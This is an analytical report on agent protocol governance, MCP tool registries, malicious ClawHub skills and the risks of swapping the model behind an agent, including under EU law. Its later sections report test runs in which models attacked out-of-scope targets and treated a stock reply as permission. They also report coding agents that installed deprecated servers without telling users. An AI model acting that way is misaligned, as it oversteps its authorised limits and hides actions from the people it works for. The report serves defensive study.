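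The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives agents a fuller identity. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, an operator registers each version of an agent under a domain name that it controls, and the registration goes into a public log. A service that receives a request can check that the registration exists and hasn't been revoked, and that the agent holds the right key. The service then decides what the agent may do. People from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, hold three of the five initial seats on the ANS steering committee. After the first election, no company may hold half or more of the seats.

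### A gap analysis of five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether a group of agents could use any existing protocol to make decisions together under rules. They compared the specifications of MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for registries of agents' identity and reputation. They looked for six functions:

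- membership, meaning rules for admitting, removing and assigning roles to participants
- deliberation, meaning a structured exchange of claims and challenges
- voting
- preservation of dissent, so that the minority's view stays in the record
- human escalation, meaning conditions under which a decision goes to a person with authority
- audit, meaning a log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct the decision

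Each protocol could earn two points per function, or twelve in total. ACP and ERC-8004 each got two, MCP and A2A each got one, and ANP got none. No protocol fully supported any function, and all five lacked voting, dissent and human escalation. Kang and Diponegoro expected the gap to narrow within six to twelve months, most likely through A2A's extension system, although nobody had yet proposed a governance extension.

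The finding on human escalation matters most for safety. MCP did let a server request input from the user, but Kang and Diponegoro gave it no credit for this, because the server asks when it needs a detail and the protocol has no rule for sending risky decisions to someone more senior. That seems right, since the booking server can ask the tenant whether Thursday suits her, but no field in the protocol lets the property company specify that any job above £500 goes to a manager. The company has to write that rule into its harness or gateway, and write it again if it changes either.

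The scores are less useful. Kang and Diponegoro counted only what a specification contains, not what people could build on it. The protocols behind the web would also score close to zero, yet governments, banks and parliaments use them every day. The six functions come from organisational theory, research on groups of agents, and rules for large companies, and they suit a committee of agents deciding whether a system meets a regulation. Kang and Diponegoro call them necessary and sufficient for governance. But most harm in this subject comes from one operator with one agent, and for that case the list omits permission for individual actions, the means to halt an agent or revoke its access partway through a task, incident reporting, and liability. MCP gets no points for OAuth scopes, nor does A2A for signed cards.

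The analysis also used the November 2025 version of MCP. MCP's only credit was half credit for audit, based partly on its sessions, which the maintainers have since removed. The July version documents how to attach tracing identifiers to a chain of calls, so that an operator can follow a task across servers. Kang and Diponegoro gave A2A no credit for a similar extension, so by their standard this wouldn't restore MCP's half credit. MCP might therefore score zero today, even though its authorisation rules have become stricter.

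Other groups are working on the audit gap outside these protocols. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over TRACE, a specification that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed together. According to @IT's *AIエージェントの監査証拠を標準化 特定クラウドに依存しないオープン仕様「TRACE」* (2026), TRACE uses hardware features to produce a cryptographically verifiable record of the software, policy, data classification and tool use in a run. An operator could use the record to show an auditor that its agent ran under the stated policy. TRACE covers only runs on machines whose owners choose to produce the record.

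### The Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when the foundation was formed in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation. Constellation Research's *Agentic AI Foundation launches with MCP, other AI agent standards* (2025) lists two other founding donations: goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructions to coding agents. In the foundation's announcement, Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, presented the donation of MCP as a way to keep the protocol open.

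The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations by 22 October. Members join in tiers, and their dues pay for the work, as in other Linux Foundation projects. The unofficial site MCPowered lists eight companies in the top tier, Platinum: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are helping to fund a standard that makes it easier for their customers to switch to competitors, presumably because it also helps them attract new customers.

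The governing board, which David Nalley has chaired since February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), handles the budget, membership and new projects. MCP's own maintainers decide on the protocol's text, under a governance structure that the MCP project formalized in November 2025. Someone who wants a change drafts a Specification Enhancement Proposal, finds a sponsor for it and argues for it in public. Platinum membership therefore doesn't by itself let a company set a rule, but companies have influence through the people they employ. For example, David Soria Parra, who speaks for the maintainers about the July version, works for Anthropic.

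The foundation's only certificate is for people. It launched the Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA) in September 2026, a supervised multiple-choice exam that costs $250 and is based on the July version of the protocol, according to @IT's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Introducing the MCPA* describes it as a way for teams to know who understands the protocol. Passing shows that an engineer knows what an access token is for, but her employer's server may still accept any token it receives.

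### What the foundation could and could not compel

The foundation could also start certifying products. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a sister body within the Linux Foundation, does this for Kubernetes, software for running programs across groups of machines. Vendors run a public set of tests, submit the results, and may call their product Certified Kubernetes only if it passes. An MCP test suite could send a server a token meant for another server, or a call whose headers don't match its body, and check whether the server rejects it. These tests need few resources and can run automatically.

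If the foundation controls the trademark, it can also refuse the label "MCP-certified" to products that fail. Large customers could then make the label a condition of purchase, and registries could require it too. The foundation can also make the official software kits safer by default. Most developers probably never change the defaults, so a kit that refused misdirected tokens unless a developer turned the check off would likely do more for safety than another MUST in the specification.

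Human approval is much harder to certify. A tester can watch an application display a confirmation box, but the operator may disable it later. The same is true of logging and every other recommendation about what happens inside the host.

The foundation also can't make anyone take the test. The protocol is open, so a developer can build a server that uses it, skip the certificate, and find customers who don't ask for one. The foundation doesn't see the calls or run the servers, and it can't disconnect anyone. These limits are largely a result of the protocol's openness. To be able to disconnect any MCP server, the foundation would need a central service that all the traffic depended on, and few of the 305 members would have joined on those terms.

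### Public bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It encourages industry to write the standards, supports open protocols, and is studying how agents should prove their identity and permissions. NIST can't require a private company to follow a standard, but federal agencies can write one into their contracts, as they have long done with NIST's standard for cryptographic modules. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much influence a federal buyer has, though in that case the government used it to remove a restriction.

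A federal requirement that agents log their tool calls and check the destination of every access token would reach hundreds of contractors, and many would probably sell the same product to their other customers. The NSA's guidance on MCP is still only advice. But a government rule would take longer to revise than the protocol does. MCP has had five versions in under two years, and an agency that wrote the November 2025 version into a contract would now be requiring sessions, which the protocol has since dropped.

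### One rule for every model

Protocol rules apply whichever model an agent uses, whereas *RefusalBench* found that the rates at which models refuse requests vary enormously from one model to the next. A server that checks whether a token was issued for it will always reject one meant for another server. If the operator switches from Claude to an open-weight model, the booking server will still refuse to book for a caller who has permission only to read the calendar. Protocol rules also limit the harm from mistakes, because an agent that misreads a tool description, or is misled by a poisoned one, can do only what its token allows.

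One objection to enforcing safety in the protocol is that it cannot judge intent. It carries a tool's name, its inputs and proof of permission, so forty false bookings would look the same as forty real ones. The maintainers could add a field for the purpose of a call, but a saboteur would enter a false purpose, such as "boiler repair". A field for the model's name would also be unreliable, because the harness fills it in and nobody verifies it.

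Following the specification does not stop an attacker who controls both the client and the server. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign owned the harness and the MCP servers, so the attackers themselves were responsible for every duty that the specification places on either end. They could have checked every token and shown every confirmation box, and still have broken into the same companies. The rules work when the two ends belong to different parties and at least one of them is honest, as when they protect a customer from a dishonest server or a server from a thief.

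This makes the objection weaker for ordinary use, where most operators are honest and the danger is a stolen token, a poisoned tool or a model's mistake. The objection holds in full when the operator means harm. Stopping such an operator requires information that the protocol doesn't carry, such as a history of complaints about a particular tool, or the fact that nobody at those forty addresses asked for an engineer.

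## Tool registries: the official MCP Registry and ClawHub

A registry could collect complaints about a tool and remove it, which would protect every agent that installs tools from that registry, whichever model the agent uses. Registries differ in how much they check. The official MCP Registry verifies little more than the publisher's name. ClawHub, the open registry for the OpenClaw agent, scans what publishers upload. OpenAI and Anthropic review the tools in the directories inside their own products.

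### What the official registry stores

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and was still a preview in late November 2026. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry holds only metadata. An entry gives a tool's name, version and description, and points to a package in a public catalogue, such as npm for JavaScript software, or to the web address of a server that the publisher runs. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, with 72,606 published versions. Of these versions, 73.1% pointed to a package and 35.9% to a remote address, so some gave both.

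Suppose a small software company wants to list the booking server that the property company's agent uses. To publish under its own web domain, it must prove that it controls the domain by adding a record to the domain's public settings or hosting a file on its website. The registry checks the record or file against the key the company logs in with. A publisher without a domain can log in through GitHub, the code-hosting site, and gets a name that contains its GitHub username. Only an organisation's owners can publish under the organisation's name, because otherwise any member could overwrite its servers, according to Model Context Protocol. If the entry points to a package, the publisher must also show that it owns the package, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026).

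These checks stop a stranger from publishing under the heating firm's domain, but they don't stop anyone from buying a domain that sounds like a heating firm. They also don't cover what the tool does. None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. Maintainers who read the entries therefore wouldn't see instructions hidden in a tool's description.

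Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive". The maintainers remove malware, spam, servers that don't work and illegal content, in which they include hacking tools. They keep servers that are badly made, duplicate others or have security flaws. They leave closer inspection to the package catalogues and to the catalogues that copy from the registry, and advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". This is reasonable for a community project with few staff, as long as somebody else inspects the servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that in catalogues nobody inspected, some entries linked to nothing or to empty folders, and one on mcp.so displayed a working GitHub access token.

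### What a removal does

If the maintainers find that the booking server is malware, they set its entry's status to "deleted", but the record stays readable unless the record itself is, for example, unlawful. Most users will never see the entry in the registry, because the registry mainly supplies other catalogues. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* expects these catalogues to copy the data about once an hour, keep their own version, and add information such as user ratings and security scans. It recommends that they keep each server's status up to date and says they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers.

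In a public discussion titled *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a member of the team behind NuGet, Microsoft's package catalogue, worried that catalogues copying the list wouldn't detect a deleted entry. Keeping the entry and changing its status avoids this problem. A catalogue that copies hourly can then drop the server within about an hour of the status change, though it isn't required to.

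None of this stops an operator or agent that knows the package's name from installing it directly from npm. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore asks people who find a malicious server to report it to the package catalogue as well. If the entry pointed to a remote address, there is no package to take down, and agents can connect for as long as the publisher keeps the server running. Companies that installed the tool before the removal still have it.

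### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes it as a harness for models such as Claude Opus or GPT-5.2. Users extend it with skills, which are packages built around a file of written instructions for the agent. Most skills on ClawHub are only text. About 10% of the 67,453 skills that *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) collected on 31 May came with separate code files. A skill has the agent's access to the user's files and accounts, so a malicious one can do nearly anything the agent can.

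In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required one text file and an account more than a week old. In late January, the security company Koi (2026) audited every skill on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent did the analysis, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked each finding. Nearly all the malicious skills seemed to belong to a single campaign that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Koi kept scanning as the catalogue grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy CERT, a security team, traced malicious skills to the accounts that published them. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) later used program analysis of both the written instructions and the code to identify 2,473 potentially malicious skills. It confirmed which were malicious by running skills and reviewing the evidence by hand.

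| Count by | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Antiy CERT, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | 5 February | – | at least 1,184 | – |
| Koi | 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The falling share is partly good news, but the methods differ too much to read it as a trend. The catalogue grew about 23-fold between the first count and the last, and ClawHub removed many malicious skills in between. Counts that check only the skills flagged by a program also miss any malicious skills the program fails to flag. Counting rules affect the totals too. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 cases by hand, counting renamed copies separately and leaving many flagged skills unreviewed for lack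 of time. Koi also sells security tools, although its list of named skills lets others check its work.

The 1,184 skills Antiy CERT counted came from only twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, so banning a few publishers can remove most of a campaign. However, *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that no skill marketplace ties publishers to a verified identity. Nobody could therefore have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers beforehand, and a banned publisher can open another account and wait a week.

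OpenClaw responded within days. It let signed-in users report skills, and in February it began sending every upload to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills the scan finds harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. ClawHub re-scans all active skills daily. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet". It has since added a scanner called ClawScan and, in June, partnered with NVIDIA to screen skills. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and automatically warns those over a threshold. If a later check finds no improvement, ClawHub may automatically act against the account.

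The cleanup seems to have worked on the malicious skills that researchers had already found. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 skills from the April count were still identifiable in the registry, all labeled malicious or suspicious. Catching new malicious skills is harder. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five that ClawHub had left available between February and May, after the scanning began. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven skill registries and confirmed 400 malicious skills, 262 of them in ClawHub and two other registries that advertise security checks.

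### What the scanners catch

*After the Party* (2026) followed ClawHub from March to July, while the number of skills nearly doubled. Individual scanners flagged about 22% to 61% of the skills they should have, and combining them by majority vote didn't produce a reliable verdict either. Users left little feedback, so ClawHub can't count on them to catch what the scanners miss.

The scanners also flag many skills. According to *Context Matters* (2026), OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.93% of the skills it checked on ClawHub, and VirusTotal flagged 36.20%. On another catalogue, Skills.sh, at least one of five scanners flagged 8,402 of 27,111 skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner.

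If 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, roughly the April share, a scanner that catches 61 of them and flags 36% of the catalogue produces 3,600 warnings, of which about one in 59 is for a malicious skill. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different months and scanners and the true number of malicious skills is probably higher. A warning can also be fair when the publisher is honest, since any skill that runs commands on a computer is risky. But people who see a warning on every third listing will soon stop reading the warnings.

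Some harmful skills don't look like malware, so a malware scanner has little to detect. Two of Unit 42's five skills used people's agents to make money for the publisher, one of them by recommending financial products that paid the publisher a commission. A human reviewer might have asked why a supposedly independent adviser always recommended the same links.

### The model companies' own directories

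OpenAI and Anthropic run reviewed directories of tools inside their own products, built on MCP. When the official registry launched, the protocol's maintainers wrote that marketplaces for particular applications should serve their users "in opinionated ways" and that large companies would keep private catalogues for their staff (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Any developer can write an MCP server without permission, but the owner of an application decides which servers to offer its users.

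Stacklok, a smaller software company, publishes detailed criteria for its reviewed catalogue, ToolHive. It accepts a fixed list of open-source licences and sets minimums for measures such as a project's popularity and number of maintainers. Human reviewers judge the documentation and the strength of the community. Stacklok separates verified tools from experimental ones and regularly repeats the automated checks.

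A reviewer can also connect to the running server, read its tool definitions and try the tools, which the official registry's records don't allow. If the official registry's maintainers discover that a listed server is malicious, they can only change a label, but OpenAI and Anthropic own their applications and can stop them from connecting to the server, which protects people who installed it months ago.

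This protection applies only inside the provider's own product, though. If the property company builds its agent in its own harness, OpenAI's directory doesn't protect it, even if the agent runs on an OpenAI model. An operator that moves from ChatGPT to Claude also exchanges OpenAI's review for Anthropic's. The providers' directories therefore tie the safety of tools to a single provider again, whereas a shared catalogue like ClawHub's treats all models alike.

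### Changes after a tool is listed

A review covers only the version the reviewer saw. Version records in the official registry can't change after publication, and an operator that installs one fixed version of a package should keep getting the same software. Many operators don't fix the version, however. According to the security company Noma, MCP servers set to "latest" download the newest package every time the agent loads them (Help Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, 2026). Skills are usually files that stay the same until the user updates them, which makes them safer in this one respect.

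A skill can still depend on something outside its file. One of the five that Unit 42 found took its recommendations from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the agent's advice at any time without editing the listing. ClawHub's daily re-scan would have checked the same file every day. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and added harmful code later, and that one family of these skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. That count may be too high, because the publishers in the January campaign had inflated theirs.

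Remote servers are the hardest case, because the publisher can replace the software behind the address without publishing a new version. How often that happens is unknown. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), Bharti followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 88.6 days and found that only 8.6% ever had their descriptions rewritten, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). But the study covers only the text in the registry, not the live tools. A publisher who changed a booking server to harm its customers would have no reason to update the description.

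A server's address can change owners. OX Security, another vendor, examined 15,465 servers in three catalogues, including the official one. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that more than 2% of their 5,095 hostnames no longer led anywhere and that some were for sale. The official registry checks who controls a domain when a publisher logs in, but someone who later bought the domain would inherit people's trust in the old listing.

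A reviewed directory can reduce these risks by keeping a copy of each approved tool definition and requiring a new review whenever the definition changes. This wouldn't reveal whether a server had started passing tenants' postcodes to somebody else without changing its definition. The property company can see through its gateway what is sent to the booking server, but only the server's operator knows where the data goes next.

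### Who is kept out

Almost anyone with a domain or a GitHub account can publish to the official MCP Registry. The exception is its ban on hacking tools, which could also exclude software that security teams use to test their own systems, depending on how the maintainers interpret the rule.

False alarms are the main problem for honest publishers on ClawHub. They can download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and upload a new version, and they can appeal a ban. The scan results presumably help dishonest publishers too, by showing what the scanner detected, but without them honest publishers would have to guess what to fix.

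Reviewed catalogues exclude the most people. The small company behind the booking server might have eleven customers, one programmer and a commercial licence. Its server would do badly on ToolHive's criteria, which favour popularity and open-source licences, even if it did exactly what the company claimed. A model company may also have commercial reasons to refuse a tool, for example if the tool competes with one of its own. A rejected developer could find the motive as hard to identify as outsiders did when OpenAI dropped Cursor.

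Manual review is also labor-intensive, and Koi observed that it can't keep up once a catalogue passes 2,000 skills. At half an hour each, reviewing the 66,157 skills in the April count would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for some 19 people, and publishers would have added thousands more by then. So operators who want human review have to keep their catalogue small or charge for the review.

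### Installing without a registry

Some people expect registries to become the natural place to enforce rules, because they think that as models become interchangeable, operators will change models more often than they change where they get tools. ClawHub gives this view some support. Its users run many different models, and deleting a malicious skill there keeps it from all of them, as long as they install through the catalogue.

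Operators can bypass a registry, and many already do so without meaning to. Glow Labs, part of Glow Security, studied sessions in which AI coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have recalled the server's name from its model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). One agent looked the package up on npm, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Another ignored the server that GitHub maintains and chose an old Anthropic example archived in May 2025. Researchers have found four serious flaws in such servers but know of no attacks that use them. The study looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so it doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers overall.

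The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Claude's chat application and OpenAI's Codex, among others. Anthropic and OpenAI thus run reviewed directories while their own agents install packages that no reviewer has approved. Removing the packages is difficult too, because npm lets an owner withdraw a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and one of the abandoned servers had 185,239. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow thinks the harness makers could refuse deprecated servers, but that "it works only if every harness does it". In many harnesses, a company's security team can already block any tool outside the company's own list by running a check before each action.

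Most people who bypass a registry this way would probably be happy to use it if their harness did so by default, so the harness's default settings matter at least as much as the registry's rules. This doesn't apply to operators who mean harm. The GTG-1002 group didn't need a catalogue, and the saboteur with the forty false bookings doesn't need a malicious tool, because a well-made booking server from the strictest directory would work.

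## Who is responsible when an operator swaps the model

Unlike the saboteur, most operators mean no harm. They change models to save money, but the change also removes part of what kept their agent safe. Often nobody else knows the model has changed. The old and new providers see only a customer leaving or arriving, and the MCP servers can't detect which model is behind a call.

### A bank moves to a cheaper model

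Suppose a bank in Ireland runs an agent that customers use to check balances, dispute card payments and report lost cards. The agent's MCP servers let it read an account, block a card and refund a fee of up to €50. It handles 200,000 conversations a month at 6 cents each. A smaller model from another company would cost 2 cents per conversation, saving €8,000 a month. To switch, the bank's engineers change the API address, API key and model name, and leave the tools, prompts and permissions alone.

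| Safeguard | After the swap | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| €50 cap on refunds | Stays if the refund server enforces it; uncertain if it is only a sentence in the prompt | Requests for larger refunds |
| Access tokens and scopes | Stay | Little, unless the new model needs wider access |
| Gateway rules and logs | Stay, but filters tuned to the old model's wording may miss the new one's | A replay of old conversations |
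| Instructions in the prompt | The text stays, but its effect may change | Every instruction that matters for safety |
| Trained refusals | Vanish; the new model has its own | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful |
| Provider's classifiers and account monitoring | Vanish; the new provider may have others | Which ones the new provider runs, and on which requests |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Changes | Poisoned tool descriptions and customer messages |
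| Approval by staff | Stays if the harness enforces it | When the agent asks, and what it does with the answer |

The old provider's promises about storing and deleting customer data also end with its contract, so the bank has to negotiate them again.

Testing takes more work than the engineers may expect. If the new model makes no serious mistake in 300 test conversations, the bank can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, since the upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n. At the bank's volume, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 failed conversations a month. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the bank would need about 30,000 clean conversations. Running those on the new model would cost only €600, so most of the expense is in writing realistic cases and judging the answers.

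### The same exercise with three models

An AISI experiment shows how much behaviour can differ when only the model changes. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put three OpenAI models through simulated security exercises. Each exercise named a computer to break into and the networks that were in scope. The model started with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and its internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people it contacted, so it could not harm anyone real. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times with a limit of 200 turns. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model itself would do.

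The testers were looking for a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker hides harmful code in software that the target uses. In this test, that software was an open-source project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the exercise. Nothing in the starting summary suggested such an attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested before its public release, attempted one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures count runs in which the model tried to deliver the code, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it.

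In the ten scenarios where Astra had behaved worst, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The bank's instructions can therefore be clear enough for one model and too vague for the next.

The other concerns approval. Whenever a model asked a question, the harness sent a standard reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so the reply made no difference to them. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs and treated the reply as approval in 44%. If the bank's harness sends a similar reply outside office hours, nobody would have noticed the problem while the old model was running.

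The percentages are weak evidence of how these models would behave at a bank. A hacking exercise is very different from a card dispute, and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. Astra's output also mentioned more often than the other models' that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. This may explain part of the increase, but Souly and colleagues can't say how much. Some of the evidence Astra cited was wrong. For example, it labelled a file fingerprint fake for having 63 characters, when it had 64.

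OpenAI reports the opposite result from its own tests, in which Astra was better than Sol at respecting safety boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be true, because the tests put the models in different situations. An operator that chose its model from either ranking would still not know how the model behaves with the operator's prompts and tools.

All three models in the experiment came from one company. An unplanned comparison across companies comes from AISI, which found in July 2026 that agents in its real cyber tests had gone beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The tests were not a controlled comparison, though, and the numbers are small.

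A new model may also be able to do more with the permissions it inherits. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had no safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A network can have such a flaw for years without trouble if the agent inside it can't exploit it. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of $168 per successful attack and GPT-6 Astra $429, so price is a poor guide to this ability.

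### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the finished AI system, and the deployer that uses it in its work. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that a company becomes a system provider when it builds its own system, even for internal use. A bank that built its agent is therefore both provider and deployer. If it bought the agent, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

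Model companies must document their models, give system builders the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Changing models doesn't make the bank a model provider, because the bank does no training. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that even a company that modestly retrains a model for its own product remains only a system provider.

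A bank can't avoid being a deployer by outsourcing. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), European Commission guidelines published in November 2026 treat whoever takes responsibility for deciding whether and how to use a system as its deployer, even if they have no technical control over it. If a vendor changes the model without telling the bank, the bank is still the deployer of a system that now behaves differently.

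How strict the duties are depends on what the agent does. For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even this simple duty can go unmet after a swap. A notice on the bank's website stays in place, but the new model may omit a notice that the old model was prompted to give.

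Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and carries much heavier duties. A bank's agent could start doing this without the bank deciding that it should. Suppose customers ask whether they would qualify for a loan. The old model sent them to an adviser, but the new one looks at their accounts and tells them they'd be refused. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, points out that the Act's rule on repurposing a system doesn't fit agents that take on a high-risk purpose by themselves.

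The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The dates below come from National Law Review, the European Commission and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

| From | Duties that apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; staff must understand the AI they use |
| August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
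| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission can fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### Whether a swap is a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the rules. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose.

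The definition covers only high-risk systems, so the bank can replace the model behind its ordinary customer-service agent every week without triggering a new assessment. There was no first assessment to compare the new model with, and most customer-service agents are probably in the same position.

For high-risk systems, responsibility depends on whether the swap counts as a substantial change. CERRE discusses a vendor that replaces the model behind a tool for screening job applicants with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether that swap is substantial depends on whether the vendor anticipated such a change in its first assessment. If a customer makes a substantial change to a vendor's system, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A bank that edits one line in the settings of a credit-scoring agent it bought could therefore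 become responsible for assessing the whole system.

Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, the provider's new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of the system that the change leaves unaffected. But a new model affects most of what matters, including accuracy, robustness and differences in results between groups of applicants. The provider might be able to reuse records of who can log in to the system.

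Providers can decide which model changes their assessment covers in advance. If it is narrow, every new model is a substantial modification, but an assessment that allowed any model would check very little. A sensible middle course would be to specify the tests and the scores that any replacement must reach. A bank that did this could change models quickly and still have evidence to show a regulator.

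Assessing one system at a time also misses effects on other systems that use its output. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor recalibrates its patient risk score. The update is within the vendor's plan, but a second vendor's alarm system relies on the score and now gets inputs that nobody validated. The bank would have the same problem if its agent's summaries of disputed payments fed into a fraud detector.

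Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes this paper. All three have an interest in updating their products without a new assessment, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. The paper's basic point, that the law leaves the line unclear, is hard to dispute. *Article 96* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the provision requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission's AI Office was still working on them in June 2026.

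### California, Singapore and the providers' terms

California relies on the courts instead. Since January 2026 a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. If the bank's new model gave a Californian customer ruinous advice, the bank could blame the model's provider for describing it wrongly, but couldn't argue that the model had acted on its own. The law doesn't require the bank to test a new model, but a company with enough money to be worth suing might do so to avoid having to explain to a jury why it hadn't.

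In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, make named people accountable, test agents before release, monitor them afterwards, and tell users what the agent can do. The advice applies to ordinary agents as well as high-risk ones, so it is closer to what the bank's engineers need than the European definition, but the bank cannot be fined for ignoring it.

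Model providers set their own conditions. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy required businesses to have a qualified person review consumer-facing advice and decisions in areas such as finance, and to disclose their use of AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit without human review. A bank that moved between these two companies would face roughly the same conditions. If it moved to an open-weight model under a permissive software licence, it might face none. In either case, the provider can't easily check whether an employee reads the answers.

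### What a gateway can and can't stop

The most useful safeguard that still works after a swap is the bank's gateway. It can remove card numbers before a request leaves the bank, refuse any model that isn't on an approved list, and hold a large refund until an employee approves it. It can apply some of these rules to tool calls using only MCP's request headers. It can also keep a single log of prompts, answers and tool inputs, in the same format for every model, so the bank can compare the new model with the old one.

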